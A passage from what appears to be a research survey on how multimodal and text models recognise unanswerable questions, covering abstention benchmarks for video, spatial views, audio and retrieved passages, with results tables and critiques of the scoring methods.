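Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 59.6% to 86.5% in telling the two groups of questions apart, but the model had learned how unanswerable questions tend to be worded. Accuracy was still 85.9% when Wu and colleagues paired the questions with random images. A model trained on the questions alone also reached 86.5%, and a simple classifier based on which words each question contained reached 85.9%. The fine-tuned model declined to name the brand of a monitor both when the logo was illegible and when "HP" was clearly visible.

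*Semantic Flip* (2026) describes a method meant to remove this shortcut. It takes an answerable question about a video and either rewrites the question so that the video does not contain the answer, or keeps the question and erases the relevant object from every frame. It then trains a small classifier on the hidden states of an unchanged Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

On 380 AbstainEQA questions, half of them unanswerable, this classifier caught 81.6% of the unanswerable questions but also rejected 47.9% of the answerable ones. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.711, while rejecting every question would have scored 0.667. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a detailed prompt caught 95% of the unanswerable questions but rejected 87% of the answerable ones. When asked to think step by step, it caught only 20% of the unanswerable questions and rejected 7% of the answerable ones.

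### Why the physics videos gave the opposite order

All six models in the AbstainEQA table abstained two to eight times as often when information was unavailable as when the question contained a false presupposition. In TRAPSBench, the physics test, models caught false premises more readily than missing visual evidence.

A likely explanation is that a fault is easy to catch when the question's wording reveals it and hard to catch when the model has to check the scene, and the two tests differ in which faults the wording reveals. In TRAPSBench, the wording reveals the false premises but not the missing evidence. In AbstainEQA, a question about who repaired a railing is suspect from its wording, because almost no recording of an empty house would show the answer, but the model has to check the recording to find out that the dining table is not round.

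TRAPSBench offers a partial test, because its questions about unobservable details are less absurd than its false premises. In the original results from Pramono and colleagues, the median model abstained on 57% of the false premises, 17% of the unobservable details, 12% of the hidden outcomes and 8% of the videos that stopped early. Most of the advantage therefore disappears when the wording is less absurd, but some remains, since the gap between unobservable details and hidden outcomes persisted in the corrected test.

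AbstainEQA's questions with ambiguous references also fit the explanation. A model has to examine the scene to tell whether a room has one picture or three, and no model abstained on more than 10.6% of these questions. Questions about personal preference don't fit, because they can usually be recognized from their wording, yet the best model abstained on only 15.1% of them.

The explanation fits robot instructions less well. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, each with a photograph. The models noticed missing objects most often, at 41.3%, and ambiguous references least often, at 2.6%. A model has to look at the photograph to know that "Give me the rubber duck" refers to nothing in it. "Move that over there" is incomplete whatever the photograph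 shows, since the robot has no earlier conversation or gesture to go by. But Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 75.2% of instructions about missing objects and only 20.5% of the incomplete ones. If wording were all that mattered, it should have abstained more often on the incomplete ones.

Having an easy alternative to abstaining may matter as much. Yeke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's most common mistake, made 964 times, was to pick one plausible target and carry on. A robot can pick up any nearby block if the instruction does not specify which, but planning how to grasp a duck that is not there is harder. Similarly, a model can give an opinion when someone asks for one, or say whether there is room on the dining table without mentioning the table's shape. Models seem to abstain most when the fault is obvious and no easy reply is available. None of these tests isolates the two factors, so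 this is only the explanation that best fits the results so far.

A single photograph rarely shows a whole room, so for some of the missing objects, the premise that they are there is unsupported rather than false. When GPT-5.4 planned to scan the desk for a missing note and then pick it up, Yeke and colleagues counted the reply as a failure. They found 287 replies of this kind. Searching is a reasonable first step for a robot that can move, as long as it doesn't assume it will find the note.

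Telling GPT-5.4 Mini explicitly when to abstain raised its abstention rate from 15.4% to 88.3% on a sample of 1,000 robot instructions. The robot should not have carried out any of these instructions, so the result does not show how many instructions the model would now wrongly refuse.

### Measuring what a view hides or distorts

A test can remove the influence of wording by keeping the question the same and changing only the camera's view. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with its benchmark, SpatialUncertain, which uses 240 simulated rooms where the software stores the size and position of every object.

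In one half of the test, a piece of furniture blocks the view of a target object. The *visibility ratio* measures how much of the target remains visible:

r_vis = target pixels visible with the obstacle / target pixels visible without it

Suppose a bookshelf covers 8,000 pixels when nothing is in front of it. If a cabinet leaves 2,000 of them visible, the ratio of visible pixels to total pixels is 0.25, and the bookshelf counts as partly hidden. If only 240 remain visible, the ratio is 0.03. Zhang and colleagues treat any object with a ratio below 0.05 as fully hidden. A question about whether the bookshelf is visible then still has an answer, but the right reply to questions about its size or position is "Cannot determine". For partly hidden objects, they kept only questions that human reviewers could reliably answer from the image.

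In the other half, both objects stay in view, but the camera moves so that their apparent sizes mislead. When the objects differ in size, the *projected-size inversion ratio* measures how strongly:

r_proj = length of the smaller object in the image / length of the larger object in the image

An object's length in an image is proportional to its real length divided by its distance from the camera. For example, two cabinets that face the camera are 0.6 and 0.9 meters wide. If the camera shows a one-meter-wide object at a distance of one meter as 600 pixels wide, the cabinets measure 120 and 180 pixels when both are three meters away, a ratio of 0.67. If the camera moves so that the smaller cabinet is 1.5 meters away and the larger one is 4.5 meters away, they measure 240 and 120 pixels. The ratio is now 2, so the smaller cabinet looks twice as wide as the larger one. The image reverses the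 true order whenever this ratio is above 1.

### Results for eight models

The prompt offered "Cannot determine" as an option, so these results do not measure spontaneous abstention.

| Model | Blocked views: correct on answerable questions | Blocked views: abstains on unanswerable questions | Misleading views: correct | Misleading views: abstains | Misleading views: follows apparent size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
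| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 42.0% | 3.8% | 27.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 45.5% | 22.8% | 16.4% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% | 29.0% | 0.8% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 15.0% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 26.6% | 8.9% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 15.6% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% | 32.5% | 4.8% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 22.6% | 6.2% | 68.4% |

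When the view was blocked, GPT-4o abstained most often on the unanswerable questions but was the least accurate on the answerable ones. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate but rarely abstained, and Gemini 3.0 Flash best balanced abstention and accuracy. The content of the image sometimes made little difference. On a smaller sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "Cannot determine" for 56.0% of the unanswerable questions when given the blocked view and 49.3% when given no image.

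When the view was misleading, every model except GPT-4o answered according to apparent size more than half the time. GPT-4o abstained often, but its abstentions are not evidence that it recognized the problem. Misleading views made up 46.6% of the questions in this half of the test and 46.8% of GPT-4o's abstentions, about the share expected if it abstained at random.

The same error appears with real photographs. Zhang and colleagues collected 35 pairs of similar objects, each photographed from two positions with a different object nearer each time. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers about which object was larger for 30 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 23. The objects did not change size between photographs, so at least one of the two answers for each of those pairs must be wrong.

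### A misleading view may still contain the answer

A view that hides an object removes evidence, but the evidence needed to correct a distorted size may still be in the image. In the cabinet example, a viewer who can tell from the floor tiles that the larger cabinet is three times as far away can multiply each cabinet's width in the image by its distance. This gives 240 × 1.5 = 360 for the smaller cabinet and 120 × 4.5 = 540 for the larger one, so the larger cabinet correctly comes out wider. Without reliable cues to distance, the same image might not show which cabinet is larger.

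Zhang and colleagues therefore count an answer that matches the real sizes as correct for misleading views, rather than treating these views as undeterminable. They report abstention separately as a cautious reply. For the blocked views, however, abstaining is the only correct response to the unanswerable questions.

One experiment suggests that models struggle to use such cues even when given them. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 209 misleading views, with the true distance of each object as text. Distance and apparent size together are enough to compare the objects, but the model mostly became less certain. A depth map, which colors each pixel by its estimated distance, raised correct answers from 25% to 33%, but also raised answers that followed apparent size from 57% to 65%. A second photograph from a better position raised correct answers to 51%. It shows the comparison directly,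 so the model doesn't have to correct for distance.

### Choosing a better view and noticing the need for one

Research on models that ask for a better picture began with still photographs. *Right this way* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 821 questions and photographs from blind people, drawn from the VizWiz datasets. Models had to choose whether to move the camera left, right, up or down, leave it in place, or conclude that moving it would not help. When a move could help, GPT-4o chose the correct direction only 19% of the time. Liu and colleagues then cropped answerable photographs so that part of the object was missing, and trained models to point the camera back towards it. One version of LLaVA-1.5 chose the correct direction 1% of the time before this training and as much as 52% of the time after it.

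Zhang and colleagues study how models choose a view separately from how they decide to look for one. In the first task, a model picks which of five views best supports a size comparison. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 70.9% of the time, GPT-5-mini 53.7% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 50.3%, compared with 20% for guessing.

The second task starts with a misleading view. The model succeeds if it answers correctly anyway, or if it abstains and then picks the best of five views. GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 28.5% of cases. It answered correctly from the first view in 15.6%, which leaves about 12.9% in which it abstained and then picked the best view. Its main problem was that it rarely abstained. When it did, in 16.7% of cases, it usually picked the best view.

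The published scores for two open models on this task do not match the task's definition. InternVL3-8B scores 0.0%, although it answered 29.0% of the misleading views correctly and should have received credit for those answers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score is also lower than its share of correct answers. These figures may count only cases where the model abstained and then chose a view, so they are not comparable with GPT-5.4's.

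### Why training produced more abstention than correct answers

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on blocked and misleading views, then tested the model on rooms it had not seen. On misleading views, the share of replies that followed apparent size fell from 58.6% to zero. Abstentions rose from 37.9% to 86.2%, but correct answers rose only from 3.4% to 13.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of just 29 misleading views, which would mean that correct answers rose from one to four.

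The model's accuracy on clear views of the same kind rose from 15.9% to 79.4%, so it could tell many clear views from misleading ones and had not simply learned to refuse. To know when to abstain, it only needs to recognize that the camera is much closer to one object than to the other, which is easier than working out their real sizes.

Probes on the original model support this. They could easily read from its hidden states which object looked larger, but did little better than chance at reading which really was. The models tested on He and Chen's photographs had an internal signal of answerability that did not show in their replies, whereas this model seems barely to have worked out the answer at all. The training also did not change the part of the model that processes images, so it could not improve what that part extracts from a photograph.

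For a robot, declining to answer is useful if it leads to a better view. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the best of five views 24.6% of the time, slightly more often than it would by guessing. A version that has learned to decline may therefore still need separate training in where to point the camera.

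## Sound recordings

Audio-language models, which take sound and text as input and reply in text, need to recognize what sound can never carry as well as what a particular clip lacks. A robot with a poor view of a cabinet can move its camera, but a second recording of a barking dog will not reveal the color of the dog's coat.

### Questions that sound cannot answer

For *AQUA-Bench*, Kuan and Lee (2026) made multiple-choice questions about recordings unanswerable in three ways. First, they removed the correct option, for example leaving only a cat, a bird, a lion and a frog for a question about a barking dog. Second, they replaced the options with ones of the wrong kind, such as moods for a question about which instrument was playing. Third, they kept the recording but asked a question that listeners could not answer from it, such as "What color is the dog?" or "Who is playing the guitar?"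 Each list also included "None of the above" or "Unanswerable" as the correct choice.

The recordings include animals, musical instruments and human sounds such as coughs. Kuan and Lee also adapted MMAU, a test of general audio understanding, and had GPT-4o write unanswerable versions of its questions. They scored a model on an unanswerable version only if it had answered the original correctly.

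| Model | Ordinary animal questions | Animals: correct option missing | Animals: sound cannot answer | MMAU: sound cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 27.8% | 19.0% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4% | 20.5% | 86.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 86.1% | 51.0% | 80.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 55.3% | 64.6% | 58.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
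| SALMONN-7B | 51.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

Audio Flamingo 2 scored 99.1% on the MMAU questions that cannot be answered from sound, while Audio Flamingo 3 scored 9.8%. One passage of the paper attributes the 99.1% to Audio Flamingo 3, but the results table lists it under Audio Flamingo 2. On the animal questions, Audio Flamingo 2 scored 99.0%, but this counts only the 27.8% of recordings in which it had correctly identified the animal. Qwen2.5-Omni's 86.5% on the same questions is stronger evidence, because that model identified nearly all the animals.

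Yet Qwen2.5-Omni detected a missing correct option only 20.5% of the time. A model can reject the question about the dog's color without listening, because sound does not show color. To detect that "dog" is missing from the options, it has to identify the bark and then reject every option. The same explanation fits most of the results for robots, where models detected faults more easily when the wording revealed them.

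Kuan and Lee report that every model improved when the instructions said to pick "Unanswerable" if the audio lacked the necessary details. Three models also improved when told to reason step by step about whether the question was answerable. Audio Flamingo 3 rose from 9.8% to 66.3% on the MMAU questions that cannot be answered from the audio, and Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 20.5% to 59.1% on questions about animals with the correct option missing. The published scores on ordinary questions are identical with and without this prompt, so Kuan and Lee probably did not rerun those questions. The models may therefore also have abstained more often on questions they should have answered.

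### Taking away the list of options

Multiple-choice tests may overstate this skill, because an option labeled "Unanswerable" is a hint, and a model that has to pick from a list cannot make up a color of its own. Kuan and Lee chose the format because it is easy to score, and they acknowledge that free replies are closer to everyday use.

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips. Some are about details that no recording could establish, such as who recorded the sound of breaking glass and with which microphone. Qwen2.5-Omni made unsupported claims in only 1.4% of its replies to these questions, so its good result on AQUA-Bench did not depend on the list of options. The rate was 34.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, and 57.4% for Qwen3-Omni, the successor to Qwen2.5-Omni.

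Some of Qwen2.5-Omni's success comes from how readily it declines to answer. For clips of speech or environmental sound, it abstained on about three quarters of the questions that went beyond the clip, and some of those questions had factual answers. The language model that graded the replies also accepted an invented-sounding detail if the reply labeled it as a guess. The grader agreed with people on 90.1% of a sample.

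All ten models did worse when the question contradicted the recording, for example by asking for the number of drum hits in a piece for solo guitar. They made unsupported claims in 49.3% to 85.0% of their replies to such questions. Some of the difference may come from the lenient treatment of guesses about who made a recording, but a model also has to detect from the audio that there are no drums.

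Soi and colleagues tried to reduce such errors with a method called audio-aware decoding. Before each word, the model scores the possible next words twice, once with the audio and once without it. The method then combines the two:

new score = 2 × (score with audio) − (score without audio)

Words that the model would have written without hearing anything become less likely to be chosen. The overall rate of unsupported replies fell for all eight models tested, but by very different amounts. Kimi-Audio's rate fell from 50.5% to 32.8%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell only from 36.1% to 35.9%. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate on details that no recording could establish rose from 1.4% to 4.4%.

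### Noise, absent speakers and denied recordings

A question about a recording can also assume a speaker who isn't there. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 192 clips of noise with the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?" and 172 questions about what a man or woman says in a clip where no such person speaks. A listener can hear that the premise of each question is false.

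Ten of the eleven models tested on the noise clips were right at most 8.4% of the time. In one published example, GPT-4o-Audio's transcript was a sentence about rising tuition costs, and MiMo-Audio's was "Thank you for watching!" The other model, Llama-Omni2, scored 99.9%, but in that example it replied that it had no access to the recording. Zhao and colleagues list this reply as an error, so it is unclear why the model scored so high.

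Other models also denied having a recording. When asked what the woman said, Gemini 2.5 Flash requested the audio, and Phi-4-Multimodal replied that the clip was missing. This is the reverse of a mirage, because the model treats an input it was given as missing. But a technical fault could produce the same replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 83.6% of the animals in AQUA-Bench but correctly answered only 10.1% of HalluAudio's yes/no questions about whether a sound was present, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Either the model refused very often or some of the audio never reached it.

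HalluAudio's scores don't measure how often models fabricate, either. Soi and colleagues had people grade about 1,000 replies from the benchmark and found far fewer fabrications than the original scoring implied. That scoring can mark a model wrong for correcting a premise or admitting uncertainty.

### A conclusion that depended on the voice

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva et al., 2026) compares two ways of answering questions about speech. The end-to-end model, Qwen2-Audio, processes the sound directly. In the pipeline, Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribes the recording, then a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers from the transcript. If the pipeline detects that a passage lacks the answer, the recording must have contained enough information to detect this, so an end-to-end model that fails on the same passage has a problem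 with reasoning rather than hearing.

The first test had 100 questions about passages read by a synthesized voice. A model wrote the 40 unanswerable questions, and people checked them. With a prompt that did not mention abstaining, Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 92.5% of the unanswerable questions, and the pipeline did so for 62.5%. A second prompt told both systems to use only the audio and gave them a sentence to reply with if the recording lacked the information. Qwen2-Audio's rate fell to 17.5%, but it also refused 61.7% of the answerable questions. The pipeline's rate fell to 2.5%, and it refused only 6.7% of the answerable ones. These results seemed to show that the problem was in reasoning.

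The second test used recordings of 40 people reading aloud and 376 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which people wrote the unanswerable questions to look answerable. With the same instruction, the pipeline invented answers to 67.7% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio to 69.8%. The pipeline also refused to answer 11.3% of the answerable questions, compared with 0.7% for Qwen2-Audio.

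Both the voice and the questions had changed, so Nesterenko and colleagues ran a paired test to separate their effects. They had a synthesized and a human reading of each of 26 passages, and they asked the same 214 questions, 126 of them unanswerable, about each version. They cut every recording to 30 seconds, the most Qwen2-Audio can process, so that the pipeline would not receive more audio.

| Invented answers to unanswerable questions, with the instruction | Model-written questions, synthesized voice | SQuAD 2.0 questions, synthesized voice | SQuAD 2.0 questions, human voice |
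|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.5% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Pipeline | 2.5% | 11.1% | 65.9% |

The last two columns are the paired test. The pipeline invented 14 answers when the voice was synthesized and 83 when a person was reading. It invented answers to 72 questions only with the human reader and to three only with the synthesized voice. If the voice made no difference, those last two counts should be about equal, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a trillion. Qwen2-Audio's change was small enough to be due to chance. The switch to SQuAD 2.0 questions hurt it, although the passages and the length of the recordings also changed at that step.

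Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the pipeline's collapse to transcription, the one component that the two systems do not share. Whisper made more mistakes with human readers, such as writing "Ontario" for "Monterey". It is less clear why such mistakes would lead a text model to invent an answer instead of declining. Perhaps garbled names make it harder to rule out that the passage mentions what the question asks about. The pipeline's accuracy on answerable questions fell much less, from 86.4% to 71.6%. Nesterenko and colleagues could test their explanation directly by correcting the transcripts by hand and asking the questions again, but they do not report doing so.

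The size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Both systems tested use Qwen language models, one program produced all the synthesized speech, and the human speakers read English text aloud rather than talking freely. Even so, a test built only on synthesized speech can make a pipeline look much better at abstaining than it would be with human speakers.

### When a model invents the same thing every time

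A common way to detect invented answers is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers contradict each other. *Semantic entropy* measures this disagreement. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) describes the method: a second model compares the sampled answers and groups two together if each implies the other, so differences in wording do not count. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups, with each group's probability estimated from the samples.

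In the first speech test, Qwen2-Audio named Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Luther's 1521 writings, although the recording did not establish this. If someone sampled ten replies to that question, and five named Gutenberg and five declined to answer, the semantic entropy would be one bit. It would be zero if all ten named Gutenberg or if all ten declined.

Nesterenko and colleagues used semantic entropy to predict which of the 235 unanswerable questions about human recordings Qwen2-Audio would answer anyway. The AUROC was 0.506, no better than guessing. For 92% of these questions, all ten samples led to the same verdict, so there was little disagreement to measure. Kuan and colleagues had found that semantic entropy was one of the better signals of wrong answers on general audio tests, but on AQUA-Bench and a test of invented sounds, the best method varied by model.

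A probe did better, with an AUROC of 0.773. It used the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, to predict what share of the ten replies would be wrong. Probes that averaged over the audio positions did little or no better than chance. The useful signal seems to arise where the model combines the question with the audio, or perhaps from the question alone. A classifier given only the question text would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study does not report one.

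The evidence for the probe is also thin. Only 25 of the 235 questions were examples of the model declining, so the AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.86. The reported figure is the best of sixteen combinations of layer and position, though several others reached 0.73 or more. Because the probe's data contained no answerable questions, its score does not measure how many good answers it would block if it were used to control when the model answers.

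### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript of the words loses much of a recording. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) presents 183 phone-call scenarios. In each, the caller's words stay the same and only the sound changes what an agent should do. In one, a caller agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Whisper's transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. They also left out every added "um" and repetition in 150 calls.

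A transcript with only one speaker is therefore almost no evidence that the caller is alone. Suppose that a second person is coaching the caller in 10% of calls, and that the transcript misses that person 35 times out of 36 and never invents one. Bayes' rule gives

P(second voice | none in transcript) = (0.10 × 0.972) / (0.10 × 0.972 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.097

The probability has barely moved from 10%. A system that treats the transcript as complete would conclude that nobody else is there.

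Transcripts also lose tone, although it is still present inside the transcription model. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including whispering, laughing and sounding sad. A probe on Whisper's last layer identified the style about 83% of the time, so the tone is lost when the model writes out the words.

Systems that process sound directly do not always use it either. When Koduru and colleagues asked three such models to describe the tone, the models were right 20% to 54% of the time, and Qwen2-Audio's descriptions depended almost entirely on the words. In Mangla's scenarios, the four leading systems all recognized the medical monitor when asked what they heard, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway. Across calls where the sound required a protective response, 28 audio systems carried out the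 routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for a pipeline that had only the transcript. *GlobeAudio* (2026) also found a benefit from sound, as replacing the audio with a transcript lowered Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy by an average of 8.69 percentage points.

Models may also guess from the words in a recording and present the guess as something they heard. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) used synthesized voices with five accents to read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most one of 15 runs per voice. It mostly named the country in the passage, and for an Australian voice reading about Italy, it answered "Italian" and cited pronunciation features that were not in the recording. Human listeners identified the accent in 19 of 25 judgments, so it was audible.

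A system that receives only a transcript should report that it has no access to the speaker's voice, but these studies offer little evidence on whether such systems do. Mangla scores a system's actions, not what it reports about its input. The grading instructions in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, do not penalize a pipeline for acting on "Kim" when the caller said "Kin", because the assistant received only the transcript. That is fair for a misheard name, but it does not test whether the assistant recognizes that it has only a transcript.

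Bartelds and colleagues gave a text model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a written question about how a caller sounded, with no audio. It labeled the caller sarcastic in five of 20 runs, distressed in none of 20, and frightened in none of 20. The published counts do not separate answers such as "no, the caller is not distressed" from answers such as "I cannot hear the caller".

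## Text passages and context windows

A short text is easier to check than a recording because a reader can confirm word by word that it lacks an answer. Researchers could therefore score "the passage does not contain the answer" as a response in SQuAD 2.0, the 2018 reading test from which Nesterenko and colleagues took many of their speech questions.

### How SQuAD 2.0 scores abstention

In the first version of SQuAD, every paragraph contained the answer to its questions, so a system could do well by picking whichever phrase seemed most related. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Crowd workers wrote each question to fit its paragraph's topic and made sure the paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle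 Protection Act of 1940. A careless reader asked to name the treaty may pick the Act. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from both people and computer systems, exactly matched the tempting one.

Each system estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when this exceeded a threshold. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scored 1 and any other reply scored 0. The best system reached 66.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for people. Always abstaining would have scored 48.9. Unanswerable questions made by a program were much easier to spot. The same design scored 83.0 and 89.6 on two sets of those.

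SQuAD 2.0 gives the same "unanswerable" label to questions with different faults. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of these questions and found that 24 asked for something the paragraph did not supply, such as who discovered the plague bacterium. Another 20 used an antonym. For example, one paragraph says the extinction of the dinosaurs let the rainforest spread, and the question asks which extinction led to its decline. Someone asking about the rainforest needs to have the mistake corrected, and someone asking about the bacterium needs another source, but a model earns full marks on both questions by abstaining.

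*Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) criticized this uniform treatment. Legal experts examined 573 questions that companies' privacy policies left unanswered. Of those that were relevant and clearly worded, 95.7% concerned something a reader could reasonably expect a privacy policy to cover. If a complete policy never mentions whether the company sells personal data, that omission may be what the user most needs to know.

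### Testing whether retrieved passages are sufficient

Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives a language model the passages that match the question. A passage can match well and still lack the answer. Suppose someone asks which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error was named after. A page about the causes of 404 errors is highly relevant but does not name the laboratory.

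Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a different test in *Sufficient Context*. A question has sufficient context if the passages support at least one plausible answer. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

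The test for sufficient context does not require knowing the correct answer, so a system can apply it while in use. It does not check whether the passages are true. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. On the same examples, Joren and colleagues compared models' replies with and without sufficient context.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstains |
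|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude's rate of wrong answers rose more than tenfold when the passages were insufficient, while GPT-4o's barely changed. All four models abstained more often than they answered wrongly here, but on three larger sets of questions, wrong answers often outnumbered abstentions, especially when a question required combining several facts.

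A model may answer less accurately with insufficient passages than with none. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because the first figure seems to cover all the questions and the second only those for which the search failed, and those questions may be harder.

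A model can sometimes answer a question correctly even when the context is insufficient. The test for sufficiency covers only the passages, but the model can also use background knowledge or guess. On the larger sets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. A system that always abstained in these cases would lose those correct answers.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

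Joren and colleagues instead combined two signals to predict whether an answer would be wrong. One was the model's own estimate c of its chance of being right. The other was a label s from a second model, equal to 1 if the passages were sufficient and 0 if not. They used logistic regression, which has the form

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁c + b₂s))

The three weights come from earlier examples, and the system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. With illustrative weights of b₀ = 2, b₁ = −3 and b₂ = −1, an answer with a confidence of 0.8 has a risk of about 0.20 if the passages are sufficient and 0.40 if they are not. With a limit of 0.30, the system gives the answer only in the first case. If the model is completely confident, the risk with insufficient passages is 0.27, so the system answers anyway.

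With a lower limit, the system answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. On one set, adding the sufficiency label raised Gemma's accuracy by more than 10% at some shares of questions answered. It made no difference for Gemma on another set, where the fitted weight on the label was zero. The second model had a small context window, so it judged the text's sufficiency in pieces of 1,600 tokens (word fragments), and the whole text counted as sufficient if any one piece did. If a question needed one fact from the first piece and another from the third, the text would be labeled insufficient even though it contained the answer.

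Training a model to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions and replaced the answer with "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. On new questions from the same dataset, its abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%. The mix of training examples may explain the drop. About 55% of the test questions had insufficient context, and if the same was true of the training questions, roughly 700 of them still trained the model to answer without enough evidence.

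### Passages that narrow the answer or mislead

Later studies examined passages that contain part of an answer or a wrong one. *CLADE* (2026) used pages edited to give only a broader category, such as "bacterial pneumonia" instead of the specific type. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page lacked the fact entirely, but on only 55.3% when the page gave the category. Two other small models showed similar drops. The questions in the second group were harder even without a page, which accounts for about half of the gap. Compared with having no page, a page that lacked the fact raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points on average, and a page with only the category raised it by 14.7.

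*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models on the same questions with different passages. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, and the prompt told the models to abstain if necessary, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage contained a planted wrong answer, such as the name of a different singer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted one. Every reply had a field for choosing "answer" or "abstain", so the low answer rate when evidence was missing does not show how often the models would abstain without being offered that choice.

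Setiawan counts every answer based on a planted passage as a failure. But no other passage contradicted the planted one, so the context was sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. A model could detect the error only if it had already learned who the right singer was, so this part of the test depends more on background knowledge than on recognizing a gap in the input. Comparing each answer with the model's answer from memory cut the failure rate to 13.3%, but also rejected many correct answers.

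### Premises that a model can use

A question can supply a fact that the passage lacks. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gives an example using a SQuAD passage about the Normans. When asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, a model replies that the passage does not give the number. When told that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each, figures the passage does not support, and asked for the total population, it computes 4,800.

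The main experiment added one unsupported premise to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The premise was either usable in a calculation ("Given that Wendi sells each of them for $3") or unusable ("Given that Wendi was born in Ohio"), and it concerned either a person in the problem or someone not mentioned there. Madiraju tested each of four open models, with 2 billion to 26 billion parameters, on 150 items for each of the four combinations. The table shows results for premises about a person in the problem. A model "flags" an item if its response states that the question cannot be answered from the information given. A response can flag an item and still give an answer, so the rates need not add up to 100%.

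| Model | Flags: unusable premise | Flags: usable premise | Answers: unusable premise | Answers: usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Across both kinds of person, flagging was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the premise was usable, and answering was 9 to 37 points higher. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One model given an unusable premise responded that the problem contained no financial information. It answered 42 without comment when given a price of $3 for the same 14 items.

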